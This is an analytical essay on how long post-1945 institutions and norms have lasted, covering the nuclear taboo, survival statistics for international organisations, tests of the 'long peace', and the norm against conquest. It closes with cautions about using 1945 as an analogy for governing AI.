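People answering a survey face no consequences for what they say. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticise the earlier experiments for leaving out real political stakes, and built their own around Donald Trump's statements on nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Sagan and Valentino think their survey probably understates the support a president would have for using nuclear weapons, because no survey can recreate the urgency and anger of a real war. Both could be right, because a real war would bring anger at the enemy but also pictures of dead civilians and protests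 from allies. Surveys cannot show which of these would affect public support more.

The scenarios also make nuclear use look more effective than it might be. In the 2026 study, participants were told that a strike would shorten the war and, in nearly every version, reduce further American deaths to zero. The Joint Chiefs had no such assurance in 1950 and doubted that the bomb would be decisive. Participants also could not choose to negotiate or withdraw, though the United States eventually did both in Vietnam.

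Leaders may also believe in the norm more strongly than the public does. McNamara and Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, are examples, although much of the evidence for their views comes from what they said or wrote years later. But public opinion can influence leaders' views. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and British and American government employees. News of public support made them more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a country without them. Public opposition to nuclear use would therefore add some safety even when a president's advisers are cautious.

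The contradiction is smaller than it first appears, because if half the public would approve of a nuclear attack, about half would not, and some of them would be furious. Nixon cancelled Duck Hook because of protests, though most Americans had not joined them. Public opinion can therefore make nuclear use politically dangerous even when a survey finds a majority in favour. It protects much less against nuclear use if a president accepts that risk or expects victory to silence the critics.

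### A norm that nobody designed

Neither the San Francisco conference nor any other produced the norm against using nuclear weapons. In the 1950s American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary, as most new weapons had. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get them.

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, traces the norm against using nuclear weapons to peace movements, countries without nuclear weapons and the UN, with some help from Cold War rivalry. The American government resisted the norm for years. Dulles complained in 1953 that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting nuclear weapons apart from all other weapons. He tried to persuade allies that nuclear weapons had become conventional, but by the late 1950s he had clearly failed. Tannenwald thinks the precedents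 set in the first fifteen years were critical, and that the later military stalemate between the superpowers reinforced a norm that had already begun to form.

The norm was probably quite contingent in those early years. General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the armed forces' special weapons project, wanted to use nuclear weapons in Korea partly to show that the United States would use anything in its arsenal. If Eisenhower had used them there in 1953, other governments might have started to treat small nuclear weapons as normal, or they might have been horrified enough to ban them. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s did not destroy the norm against chemical weapons, and governments agreed on a stronger treaty in 1993.

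Some restraint would probably have developed even without the norm. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, both had good reason to avoid a nuclear war whatever they thought of its morality. The norm probably made the most difference in wars against countries that could not retaliate, and in the years before the Soviet Union could strike back effectively.

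## How long international organisations survive

Researchers can compare the UN, the IMF and the World Bank with hundreds of other international organisations to see whether lasting eight decades is unusual. They cannot make the same comparison for the norm against using nuclear weapons, which has no members or headquarters.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 (39%) had ended. Political scientists had mostly assumed that such organisations rarely end.

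Many of these organisations had a formal successor. A new organisation took over the work of 61, and another 40 merged with an existing body. Members dissolved 58 outright and let 48 lapse into inactivity, so only about a fifth of the 561 ended without a formal successor. The League of Nations counts as one of the 61 because the UN took over several of its functions.

### Estimating lifespans from bodies that are still alive

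The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within 20 years. These figures understate how long organisations last because they exclude those that survived. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

Survival analysis, a method common in medical research, avoids this mistake by counting each organisation for as long as researchers can observe it. Suppose two of ten organisations end at age 10, so 80% survive past that age. Four of the other eight are only 15 years old when the data stop, so they leave the calculation at that age without being counted as having ended. One of the remaining four ends at age 20, so 75% of that group survive past 20. The estimated chance of lasting beyond 20 years is therefore 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, even though the three organisations that ended lasted only about 13 years on average.

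Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, applied this method to 150 organisations. They drew most of them at random from a list of 534, in proportion to region and field of work, and added six prominent ones the draw had missed, including the UN and the IMF. By 2014, 89 of the 150 still existed and 36 had died. Of the other 25, members had replaced 16 with new organisations and absorbed nine into existing ones.

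The median survival time for international organisations was about 65 years. The UN and the IMF both reach 81 in 2026, so they have outlived the typical organisation, but not by an extraordinary margin. The risk of an organisation ending was highest in its first 20 to 30 years and levelled off at around 40 years.

### Why older organisations are safer

Path dependence predicts this fall in risk with age, since members invest more in an organisation the longer they use it. But the average risk would also fall if the weakest organisations ended first. Suppose that half of a group of 100 organisations face a 10% risk of ending each year and the other half face 1%. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 20 years, about six of the higher-risk organisations and 41 of the lower-risk ones remain, and the average risk is down to 2.2%, although no organisation has become safer.

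Outside shocks also affect survival. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 25% of existing organisations ended in the 1930s and 29% in the 1940s, compared with 5% in the 1980s. The share rose again to 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. This pattern fits the idea that upheaval makes it easier to abandon or replace an institution.

Young organisations suffer most in such periods. A follow-up paper, *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), reports that 55% of bodies less than ten years old ended between 1939 and 1949, compared with 11% between 1950 and 1955. The first period is nearly twice as long, but the yearly risk was still at least three times as high.

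The organisations founded around 1945 were therefore lucky in their timing. They were youngest, and probably weakest, when power was shifting relatively slowly among the major states. The League was only nine years old when the Great Depression began. If another world war had broken out in 1955, the UN might have looked much like the League, however good its Charter was.

### Members and tasks

The First World War is a useful comparison because it affected 47 organisations at once. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts 16 of them as casualties of the war, including those that ended within ten years of the peace settlement.

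| Organisations operating in 1914 | Number | Casualties of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical or scientific work | 19 | 2 |
| Social welfare | 12 | 4 |
| Economic cooperation | 10 | 6 |
| Security | 2 | 2 |
| Global membership, any task | 25 | 4 |
| European membership, any task | 12 | 9 |

The organisations that survived had 14 members on average in 1914, twice as many as those that did not. An organisation with many members can lose a few and still have enough money and support. If its members are spread around the world and war breaks out in one region, members elsewhere still have a reason to keep it.

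Across the full two centuries, organisations with more members were also less likely to end. That evidence is weaker, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni measured the membership of defunct organisations when they closed. The League had 58 members at its peak and 23 when it closed, so it would count as a small organisation even though it had shrunk because it was failing. The comparison from 1914 avoids this problem by using membership before the shock.

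Among regional organisations, 41% ended, compared with 28% of global ones. These simple shares are more informative than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's calculation that European organisations were seven times as likely to end as global ones. That calculation holds other features constant, including whether membership is restricted. Regional bodies nearly always restrict membership, and in the same calculation such restrictions are associated with a much lower risk of ending.

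Technical organisations tend to last, partly because governments need their services whoever is in power. The Universal Postal Union has operated since 1874 and the International Telecommunication Union since 1865. When a technical organisation ends, a successor often takes over. Security organisations are more than twice as likely as technical ones to end, and their members tend not to replace them.

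The UN's task raises its risk of failing, but its large membership lowers that risk. It started with about 50 members, while the organisations that survived the 1940s had averaged 23 at the start of the war. By these measures, including nearly everyone gave the UN a better chance of survival than the smaller club of great powers that some planners preferred.

### The protection of a large staff

Debre and Dijkstra's strongest finding is that organisations with more than 50 permanent staff are much less likely to end. They estimated a hazard ratio, which is one group's risk of ending in a given year divided by another's. Their method allows the risk to change as organisations age, but assumes the ratio between the groups stays the same.

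The statistical model estimates the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio for a large staff at −2.31, with a standard error of 0.78. This corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.10, meaning that organisations with large staffs had about a tenth of the yearly risk. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.02 to 0.46, so a large staff might nearly eliminate the risk or only cut it by about half.

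These differences compound over time. A small organisation with a constant 1% annual risk of ceasing to exist would have a 45% chance of lasting 80 years. With a tenth of that risk, the chance would be 92%, or 98% and 69% at the two ends of the confidence interval.

The UN, the IMF and the World Bank each employ thousands of people. If each had a 92% chance of lasting 80 years, and their fates were independent, the chance of all three lasting that long would be about 79%. For three small organisations, it would be 9%. On these assumptions, the survival of all three doesn't require an explanation specific to 1945.

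The true effect is probably smaller, however. The figure of −2.31 covers only the years since 1945, and a fuller model going back to 1815 gives −1.46, a hazard ratio of about 0.23. Debre and Dijkstra also had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had ended. They classified an organisation as small if they found some information about it but no sign of a sizeable staff. Some forgotten organisations with large staffs may therefore have been counted as small, which would make small organisations look more fragile than they are.

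Only four organisations with large staffs in the sample ceased to exist: the League, the commission that ran the Allied occupation of the Rhineland, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation and a bureau for computing. With so few, reclassifying even one would matter, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts the League as replaced. The six prominent organisations that Debre and Dijkstra added by hand all still existed in 2014. Leaving them out lowers the overall share of survivors only from 59% to 58%, but choosing organisations for their present importance favours those that grew large and survived.

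Powerful states may give more staff to the organisations they intend to keep, so even a precise estimate would not show that staff keep an organisation alive. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this and leave the question open.

Staff did help in some cases. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency's officials persuaded other governments to give more. After the 2008 financial crisis, IMF staff helped find a new role for the Fund, which many had thought was no longer needed.

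The Bank for International Settlements shows that an organisation can survive even when the strongest state wants to close it. Seven countries founded it in 1930, mainly to handle Germany's war reparations, which ended two years later. The Bretton Woods conference called for its liquidation because it had helped Germany during the war, and because White and Keynes saw it as an obstacle to the IMF. European central bankers lobbied to keep it. In 1948 it agreed to return looted gold, and the conference's resolution was quietly dropped.<br>

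The Bank's expertise and its own income had kept it useful to those central bankers, and from 1950 it ran the payments system for Western Europe's recovery, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes.

In other cases, powerful states still decided whether an organisation survived. The international commissions for the Rhine and the Danube both had strong powers of their own, and both survived the First World War. After 1945 the Western allies controlled the Rhine, while the Soviet Union dominated the Danube and refused to restore the old commission there. The Rhine commission, founded in 1815, still operates.

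Debre and Dijkstra found no clear effect on an organisation's survival from a decline in the leading member's power, fighting between members, or how democratic the members were. The result on democracy counts somewhat against Ikenberry's view that democracies build more lasting institutions. But the study included only 36 organisations that died, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

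### Do flexible rules help?

The theory of rational design implies that flexible organisations should cope better with shocks. Debre and Dijkstra tested this by checking founding treaties for four features: a right to withdraw, a way to amend or end the treaty, a loosely worded mandate, and majority voting. Organisations with three or four of these features ceased to exist at about the same rate as those with fewer (hazard ratio 1.03).

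The evidence is too weak to support Debre and Dijkstra's conclusion that the theory needs revision in light of this result, which they call surprising. The confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.8, so flexibility might cut the yearly risk by more than half or nearly triple it. The treaties also offer little variation to study, since only about a quarter lack rules on amendment or withdrawal.

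A clause can also be hard to use, like the UN Charter's amendment procedure. Members mostly adapted the Charter through unwritten practices instead, which a study of founding treaties cannot measure. The finding is a reason to doubt that amendment and exit clauses are enough to make an organisation last, but it does not show that adaptability is useless.

Majority voting was a partial exception. Twelve of the 60 organisations that allowed it died, after 15 years on average. Those that survived their early years were then less likely to die than organisations that required consensus, perhaps because they could still make decisions when members disagreed.

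Replacement followed a different pattern from death. Organisations with more elaborate institutions, such as procedures for settling disputes, faced about a fifth of the yearly risk of replacement that less elaborate ones did. Organisations whose members disagreed more were more likely to be replaced. A large staff made no clear difference. These findings support the idea that members keep an imperfect institution when a new one would be hard to build, though the study includes only 16 replacements.

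### When members leave

Governments have left international organisations 488 times since 1914, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). The study finds that governments often leave to press for changes, and often return.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier working paper by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, used data up to 2014 to test whether organisations die because members leave. The exit of a single member made no clear difference. When a third of the members left, the risk of death was about three times as high as when few or none did. Such large departures are rare. Only 12 of the 130 deaths in the data followed any withdrawal, and in 40% of cases the state that left later rejoined.

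Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also report that an organisation becomes safer when the strongest state in a region leaves, perhaps because the remaining members reform it, but their figures do not support such a strong claim. They found 39 instances, counted by organisation and year, and no organisation died in the year of the exit. But only about 0.7% of organisations die in a typical year, so there would be a 76% chance of seeing no deaths in 39 cases even if the exits had no effect.

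The United States left 11 organisations in the period studied, all of which survived. It later rejoined five of them, including the International Labour Organization in 1980, three years after leaving. This is mildly reassuring about the American withdrawals of 2026, but the earlier exits were spread over many decades, and no past case resembles a leading state leaving dozens of organisations at once.

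Counting members also misses how much each one pays. When the United States leaves an organisation with nearly 200 members, the membership falls by about half a per cent, but the budget may fall by a fifth. The organisation will probably survive, but it will have fewer staff and do less.

### Organisations that exist but do little

The political scientist Julia Gray calls organisations "zombies" if they survive in name but do very little. Some later revive, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's summary of Gray's work. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped holding meetings in 1994 after Libya refused to take its turn in the presidency, and resumed them in 2012. Gray finds that organisations are more active when they have capable staff who can act independently.

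Most survival studies cannot detect when an organisation loses one of its main functions but continues to exist. They count an organisation as alive if it keeps its members and secretariat and holds a full meeting at least once every ten years. By this measure, the WTO is alive even without a working appeals court, and the IMF is an unbroken success despite the end of the par value system for exchange rates.

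An organisation can also survive because it is useful to a few powerful members. *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations* examines 534 organisations and finds that those with overlapping work are more likely to survive, a surprising result if they compete for the same money. The effect appears only when the organisations share members, and it is strongest when powerful states dominate them. Such states can take each problem to whichever body is most likely to give them the answer they want. Members must also agree to close a redundant organisation, and a few may still find it useful.

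### National constitutions as a second benchmark

An organisation can outlive its rules, so it helps to compare the settlement with national constitutions, which consist of rules. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, puts the expected lifespan of constitutions written since 1789 at about 19 years, far below the median of 65 years for international organisations. The two figures are different kinds of average, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. One likely reason for it is that a coup or revolution can end a constitution, while an international organisation can carry on when one member's government falls.

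Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend, more detailed, and written with more groups taking part. The amendment result fits design theory but differs from Debre and Dijkstra's result for organisations. A government that cannot amend its constitution may have to replace it, whereas members of an international organisation can more easily ignore or work around a rule.

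Two constitutions from the 1940s have lasted far longer than average. American occupation officials drafted Japan's in about a week in February 1946, and it took effect in May 1947. It went more than 75 years without an amendment. Japanese governments instead reinterpreted it, much as UN members did with the Charter, and kept armed forces despite an article renouncing them. West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 was meant to be provisional, but when Germany reunified in 1990, the eastern states joined under it. German legislators have amended it more than 60 times.

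If constitutions had the same risk of ending every year and lasted 19 years on average, only about 2% would last as long as these two. The real chance is higher, because the risk probably falls with age.

Japan and West Germany are famous partly because their constitutions lasted, so they are weak evidence about the typical constitution of the period. Both countries also had American military protection and decades of fast economic growth, which may have helped their constitutions last more than anything in the texts did. France, one of the victors, adopted a new constitution in October 1946 and replaced it 12 years later, during the war in Algeria.

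## War and conquest since 1945

The UN has lasted eighty years, but an organisation can survive without achieving its purpose. Its founders wanted above all to prevent another world war, and the Charter lists peace and security first among the UN's purposes. Since 1945 the great powers have mostly avoided fighting each other, and states have almost stopped annexing whole countries. The evidence of a real change is much stronger for conquest than for war.

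### Could the long peace be luck?

The historian John Gaddis coined the phrase "the long peace" in 1986 for the period since the Second World War. He meant only that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, so if China already counted as a great power, the peace between great powers began in 1953.

A long gap between wars can happen by chance. Suppose great-power wars broke out at random, once every 50 years on average (an invented rate). The chance of none in 80 years would be e^(−80/50), or about 20%. The gap would have to last 150 years before the chance fell to 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

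The real rate before 1945 was probably higher. At least seven wars between great powers began between 1815 and 1945, or about one every 19 years. At that rate, the chance of having no such war in the 73 years since Korea would be only about 2%. But the formula assumes that wars are independent, and four of these seven began between 1854 and 1870, with the next not until 1904. Such clustering makes long gaps more common. Europe also had more great powers to fight each other in the nineteenth century. The present gap is probably more than luck, but seven wars are too few to be sure.

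Most researchers therefore study all wars above a certain size. This gives them more cases, though it no longer isolates the great powers.

### Tests that find no change

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) uses the Correlates of War database, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 with at least 1,000 battle deaths each. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Battle deaths per war roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rare, but much less rare than one might expect. A war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare.

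Clauset's follow-up chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), illustrates this with people's heights. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past these people in a line could see many short ones and wrongly conclude that giants had died out.

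Clauset tested whether the years since 1940 look unusual by simulating histories in which the odds of any given war being large never changed. Each simulation kept the real starting dates of the wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the sizes of all 95. "Large" wars were those in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were actually 10 of these from 1914 to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003. Yet 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

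That figure includes a quiet period anywhere in the 181 years. A fairer test of a settlement made in 1945 fixes the dates in advance. A given 64-year period would have about 8.5 large wars on average, and by a rough calculation, five or fewer about 15% of the time. The long peace is somewhat more surprising by this test, but still not strong evidence of a change. From 1823 to 1913 a large war began about once every ten years, not much more often than the postwar rate of once every 12.8 years.

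The postwar pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before Clauset's test could distinguish it from chance. Even if no large war had followed 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset said that a model with more information, such as who fought whom and why, might take less time.

University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes Clauset as concluding that, statistically speaking, efforts to create peace "have not changed the frequency of war". This conclusion is too strong, because a test that needs another century to detect a change cannot show that none has occurred. Clauset's own chapter rules out only a dramatic change.

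The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead*. Apart from a drop in new conflicts after the Cold War, he found no decline in how often wars start, how deadly they are or how readily they escalate. According to Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the typical rate at which states started conflicts, excluding the world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half.

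Part of that rise may reflect the growing number of states. Twenty states form 190 pairs, while 190 states form nearly 18,000. War has therefore become much rarer per pair. But most of the new pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, were never likely to fight, so counting every pair exaggerates the decline.

Braumoeller's figures on escalation are the most worrying. If states fight 50 wars in the next century, he estimates about a 13% chance that at least one will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). That implies a risk of only about 0.3% for each war, so one could reasonably expect any single war to stay below that threshold.

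Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the first century that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civil wars and some mass killings by dictators. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, so Cirillo and Taleb considered sixty years without one far too short to prove a decline. If such conflicts come at random, the chance of going sixty years without one is about even.

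However, for most of those 2,000 years the world had too few people for many wars to kill 5 million. When Cirillo and Taleb scaled each death toll to today's population, the average gap between wars of that size shrank to 35 years, which puts the chance of a sixty-year gap at about 18%. Such a gap is still consistent with luck, but less so than the unscaled death tolls suggest.

### Tests that find a break around 1950

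Other statisticians search for a change point, a date at which the pattern of wars shifted. They split the series at each possible date and test whether two patterns fit the data much better than one. They also have to penalise extra splits, because cutting the series into enough pieces will always improve the fit.

*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) applied such a method to the same 95 wars and found that battle deaths most likely shifted downwards in 1950. It modelled wars of all sizes, while earlier studies had concentrated on the largest. The date is uncertain. Hjort told Science Norway that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, and the team's earlier estimate was 1965.

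Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for several breaks and included civil and colonial wars. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and less certain ones in the 1830s and in 1994. They found no break when they ran the method on wars between non-state groups, which shows that the method does not find a break in every series.

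The data may matter more than the method. The Correlates of War list leaves out early wars unless Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. This makes the age of empire look far more peaceful than it was. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, instead uses Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 with at least 500 battlefield deaths each.

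| | 1800–1899 | 1900–1950 | 1951–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional wars per year | 1.5 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| Wars with over 100,000 killed in battle | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Such wars per century, at that rate | 3 | 14 | 7 |

If wars had continued to begin at the average rate of 1800 to 1950, about 82 would have begun in the next 61 years. Only 49 did, and the chance of so few at the earlier rate is below one in 10,000. If we count only wars above the median size of about 4,200 deaths, the chance of seeing as few as occurred is about 3%.

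The evidence of a decline disappears for the largest wars. Ten wars with over 100,000 battle deaths began in the 151 years to 1950. At that rate, four would have begun in the next 61 years, and four did. Spagat and colleagues warn that with so few large wars, their test would probably miss even a sizeable decline. They find stronger evidence of a decline when they divide deaths by world population. Dividing by population is a sensible way to measure the danger to an average person, but it doesn't show that governments have become more careful.

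Battle deaths are also an imperfect measure of war. Some of the decline may reflect better medicine rather than less fighting, since many soldiers now survive who would once have died. But the count leaves out disease, which killed more American soldiers than the enemy did in every war before the Second World War.

Wars have probably become less frequent since about 1950, but nobody can yet tell whether the risk of an enormous one has fallen. Even if the pattern of wars did change in 1950, that would not be clear evidence that the UN Charter caused the change. Spagat and colleagues emphasise the Korean War, in which each side tried and failed to conquer the other's half of the country, with terrible loss of life. They think the superpowers learned from it to keep their wars limited.

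### The ban on taking territory

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter allows force in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. It does not define territorial integrity, but lawyers generally take the term to protect existing borders, according to the UN Watercourses Convention's *Territorial integrity*.

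In 1970 the General Assembly declared that states should not recognise the acquisition of territory by force as legal. A conqueror can therefore hold land for decades without gaining legal title, which makes the land harder to sell, borrow against or trade from. But if the conqueror is a permanent member of the Security Council, it can veto Council action to remove it.

Governments had already renounced war as an instrument of national policy before the Charter, in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the pact was the real turning point. Before it, war was a lawful way to settle a dispute, and the winner could keep what it took. By their count, states conquered territory about once every ten months before 1928, but only about once every four years after 1948.

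The obvious objection is that Japan, Italy and Germany repeatedly seized territory in the decade after signing the pact. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the victors later reversed most of those conquests while leaving older ones alone. The pact may have given the victors a rule, but they needed armies to enforce it, and they let the Soviet Union keep the Baltic states and eastern Poland.

Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds even earlier limits on conquest in nineteenth-century European law, at a time when the same powers were building empires elsewhere. Given these precedents, some ban on conquest would probably have existed even without the San Francisco conference that adopted Article 2(4), though fewer states might have accepted it.

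### Whole countries and small pieces

Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, credits the norm against conquest with a sharp fall in the violent death of states after 1945. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared from the map about once every three years. At that rate, another 27 would have disappeared by now, even without allowing for the many weak new states that decolonisation created. Instead, the violent death of states has almost stopped, and luck cannot plausibly explain a drop this large.

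There are a few exceptions, depending on the definition. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in the mid-1970s, and Iraq annexed Kuwait for seven months in 1990 and 1991. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, but the United States wanted to replace those countries' governments and left their borders unchanged.

*The Territorial Integrity Norm* (Zacher 2001) describes a similar decline in forcible changes to borders. About 80% of wars over territory before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30% of those after it. There were still about forty such wars after 1945, which is a lot for a period when conquest was supposed to be unacceptable.

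Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, used new data to show that attempts to take small pieces of territory continued while attempts to conquer whole states became rare. Governments that wanted land before 1945 often started a war and occupied a large area, but today they are more likely to seize a small area and try to avoid a war. In slides published by NSI (2018), Altman defines this tactic, the fait accompli, as taking a limited gain without permission in the hope that the other side will give way. Governments increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, and sometimes they miscalculate.

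The answer therefore depends on what is counted. The Economist used Altman's data to report that violent bids for territory had fallen from roughly one a year to almost none, but only after leaving out small islands and unpopulated areas. The latest version of Altman's data covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

Altman concludes that governments are avoiding war rather than respecting borders, because if they thought taking land was wrong, they would have stopped taking small pieces too. The argument is strong, but ownership of small islands and border posts is often disputed, so a government can seize one and sincerely claim to be taking back its own territory. That claim is much harder to make sincerely about an entire neighbouring country, which may be why the norm against conquest works better there.

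The motives for small seizures can also be petty. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that the value of the land usually cannot explain these seizures. They suggest that officers often take territory because being seen to do so helps their careers.

### Ukraine and other recent cases

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was close to a textbook fait accompli. Its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was much more like the conquests of the 1930s. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls the invasion an outlier because Russia tried to capture an entire sovereign country, and describes the norm against conquest as "crumbling".

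Russia's attack on Ukraine does not by itself bring back the old rate of conquest, at which several states would have disappeared since 2014. Ukraine has survived, though Russia held about a fifth of it at the end of 2025. In October 2022 the General Assembly rejected Russia's claim to four more Ukrainian provinces by 143 votes to 5. The vote did not free any territory, but it showed that governments still refuse to treat conquest as normal.

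Recognising Russia's gains in Ukraine would damage the norm against conquest more than the invasion did. In 2019 the United States recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights, which Israel had taken from Syria in 1967. An American draft peace plan of November 2025 would have recognised Crimea and two other Ukrainian regions as Russian in practice. If the UN's strongest member accepts such gains, other governments have less reason to expect that their own conquests will be refused recognition.

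Smaller cases have continued too. Israeli troops moved into a UN buffer zone in Syria in December 2024. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids threats as well as attacks, and in January 2025 President Trump refused to rule out force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. He said a year later that he would not use it.

Recent events have also weakened the case for optimism about war. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, pointed out that the world had gone seventeen years without a clear war between states, the longest such period since before Napoleon, but Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war two months later.

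The war in Ukraine is large by Clauset's measure, but it doesn't break his postwar pattern of about one large war every 13 years. It matters more for Spagat and colleagues, who calculate that four wars in the largest quarter between 2012 and 2031 would be enough to undo a significant decline for wars of that size. Ukraine is one, and the wars in Tigray and Sudan may be two more, since Project Mars also counts non-state armies.

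### Rival causes of peace

Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation for peace between great powers. All five permanent members of the Security Council have had them since China's first test in 1964, and no two of them have fought a full-scale war since. But there is no pair without nuclear weapons among them for comparison, so statistics cannot isolate the effect. The earlier fighting in Korea fits the theory, because China had no bomb then, but it is only one case.

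Nuclear weapons also don't prevent all fighting. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan have fought several times since both tested bombs in 1998. And nuclear weapons can't easily explain why countries without them have stopped conquering each other. Even where they make war less likely, they may not save lives on average. If they made a great-power war ten times less likely but twenty times as deadly, expected deaths would double.

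American power explains other cases. The United States protected Western Europe and Japan, and Reiter credits American mediation with calming South Asia in 1999 and 2002. But in 1974 Turkey, an American ally, seized the north of Cyprus. Braumoeller finds that international orders mostly keep the peace among their members while making war with outsiders more likely. This fits Ikenberry's theory of the Western order and Glaser's objection that the theory explains little about relations with states outside that order.

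Many scholars, including Reiter, argue that trade and democracy reduce war, but the evidence on trade is mixed. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeated an earlier study of smaller disputes, using full-scale wars instead, and found no clear effect of trade or alliances. Democracies rarely fight each other, which helps explain peace within Western Europe but not why the two strongest Cold War rivals, a democracy and a dictatorship, avoided war with each other.

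These causes also tend to occur together. France and West Germany were both democracies, traded heavily, belonged to the same organisations and had American protection, so the peace between them supports every theory at once. Peace also encourages trade and helps democracies to survive, so even where these are closely correlated with peace, peace could be the cause.

*Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) supplements data on battle deaths with evidence about attitudes, measured by how often the term "anti-war" appears in books. But the method assumes that the two measures changed at the same moment as part of the same process, so it cannot show that a change in attitudes caused the decline in war.

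Treaties offer more variation because only some states signed them. Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2009), in *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, studied two centuries of these treaties. General guarantees of territory were associated with less conflict, while treaties that banned only the seizure of territory by force were associated with more. This second result may arise because governments that already fear war are more likely to sign such treaties. The strongest effect came from pressure by other states that had accepted the norm, which suggests that a ban works mainly through third parties.

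Article 2(4) of the UN Charter applied to the invasions of both Kuwait and East Timor, but it was enforced only where a powerful state wanted to enforce it. When Iraq annexed Kuwait, the Security Council authorised force and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out. When Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, the Council told it to withdraw, but the United States wanted to keep a Cold War ally and did little, and Indonesia stayed for 24 years.

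## What 1945 can and cannot teach about governing AI

Anyone who takes a lesson for AI from the 1940s is arguing by analogy. An analogy can be good evidence only if the same mechanism is at work in both cases.

American and British officials had drafted most of the UN Charter before the San Francisco conference opened, and the delegates largely kept to the draft, probably because negotiators who are short of time work from whatever text is ready. That reason isn't peculiar to the 1940s, so it should hold for AI too. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants wanted to control atomic energy at the mine, which made sense because nobody could build a bomb without uranium or thorium. But their idea helps with AI only if AI also requires an ingredient that is hard to hide.

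Even a carefully drawn lesson can fail. The analyst may have misread the past, the mechanism behind the lesson may be missing today, or something new may outweigh it. Someone who is 80% confident of avoiding each of these problems, and treats them as independent, should give the lesson about a 51% chance of holding.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the attempt to control atomic energy is close to a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise against drawing conclusions from the failure itself and instead examine how officials handled information, formed beliefs and chose strategies. The episode contains many such decisions, although the same few people made most of them.

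### Choosing what to compare

Writers can easily pick a comparison that supports their conclusion. In *AI Needs You*, Verity Harding draws hope for democratic control of AI from the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in international law, calls these "curious examples", since private interests now drive space exploration and the internet's openness also helped surveillance to spread. The essay suggests limits on weapons of mass destruction and the spread of public utilities as better cases. But those are success stories too, so they are little help in estimating how often such efforts fail.

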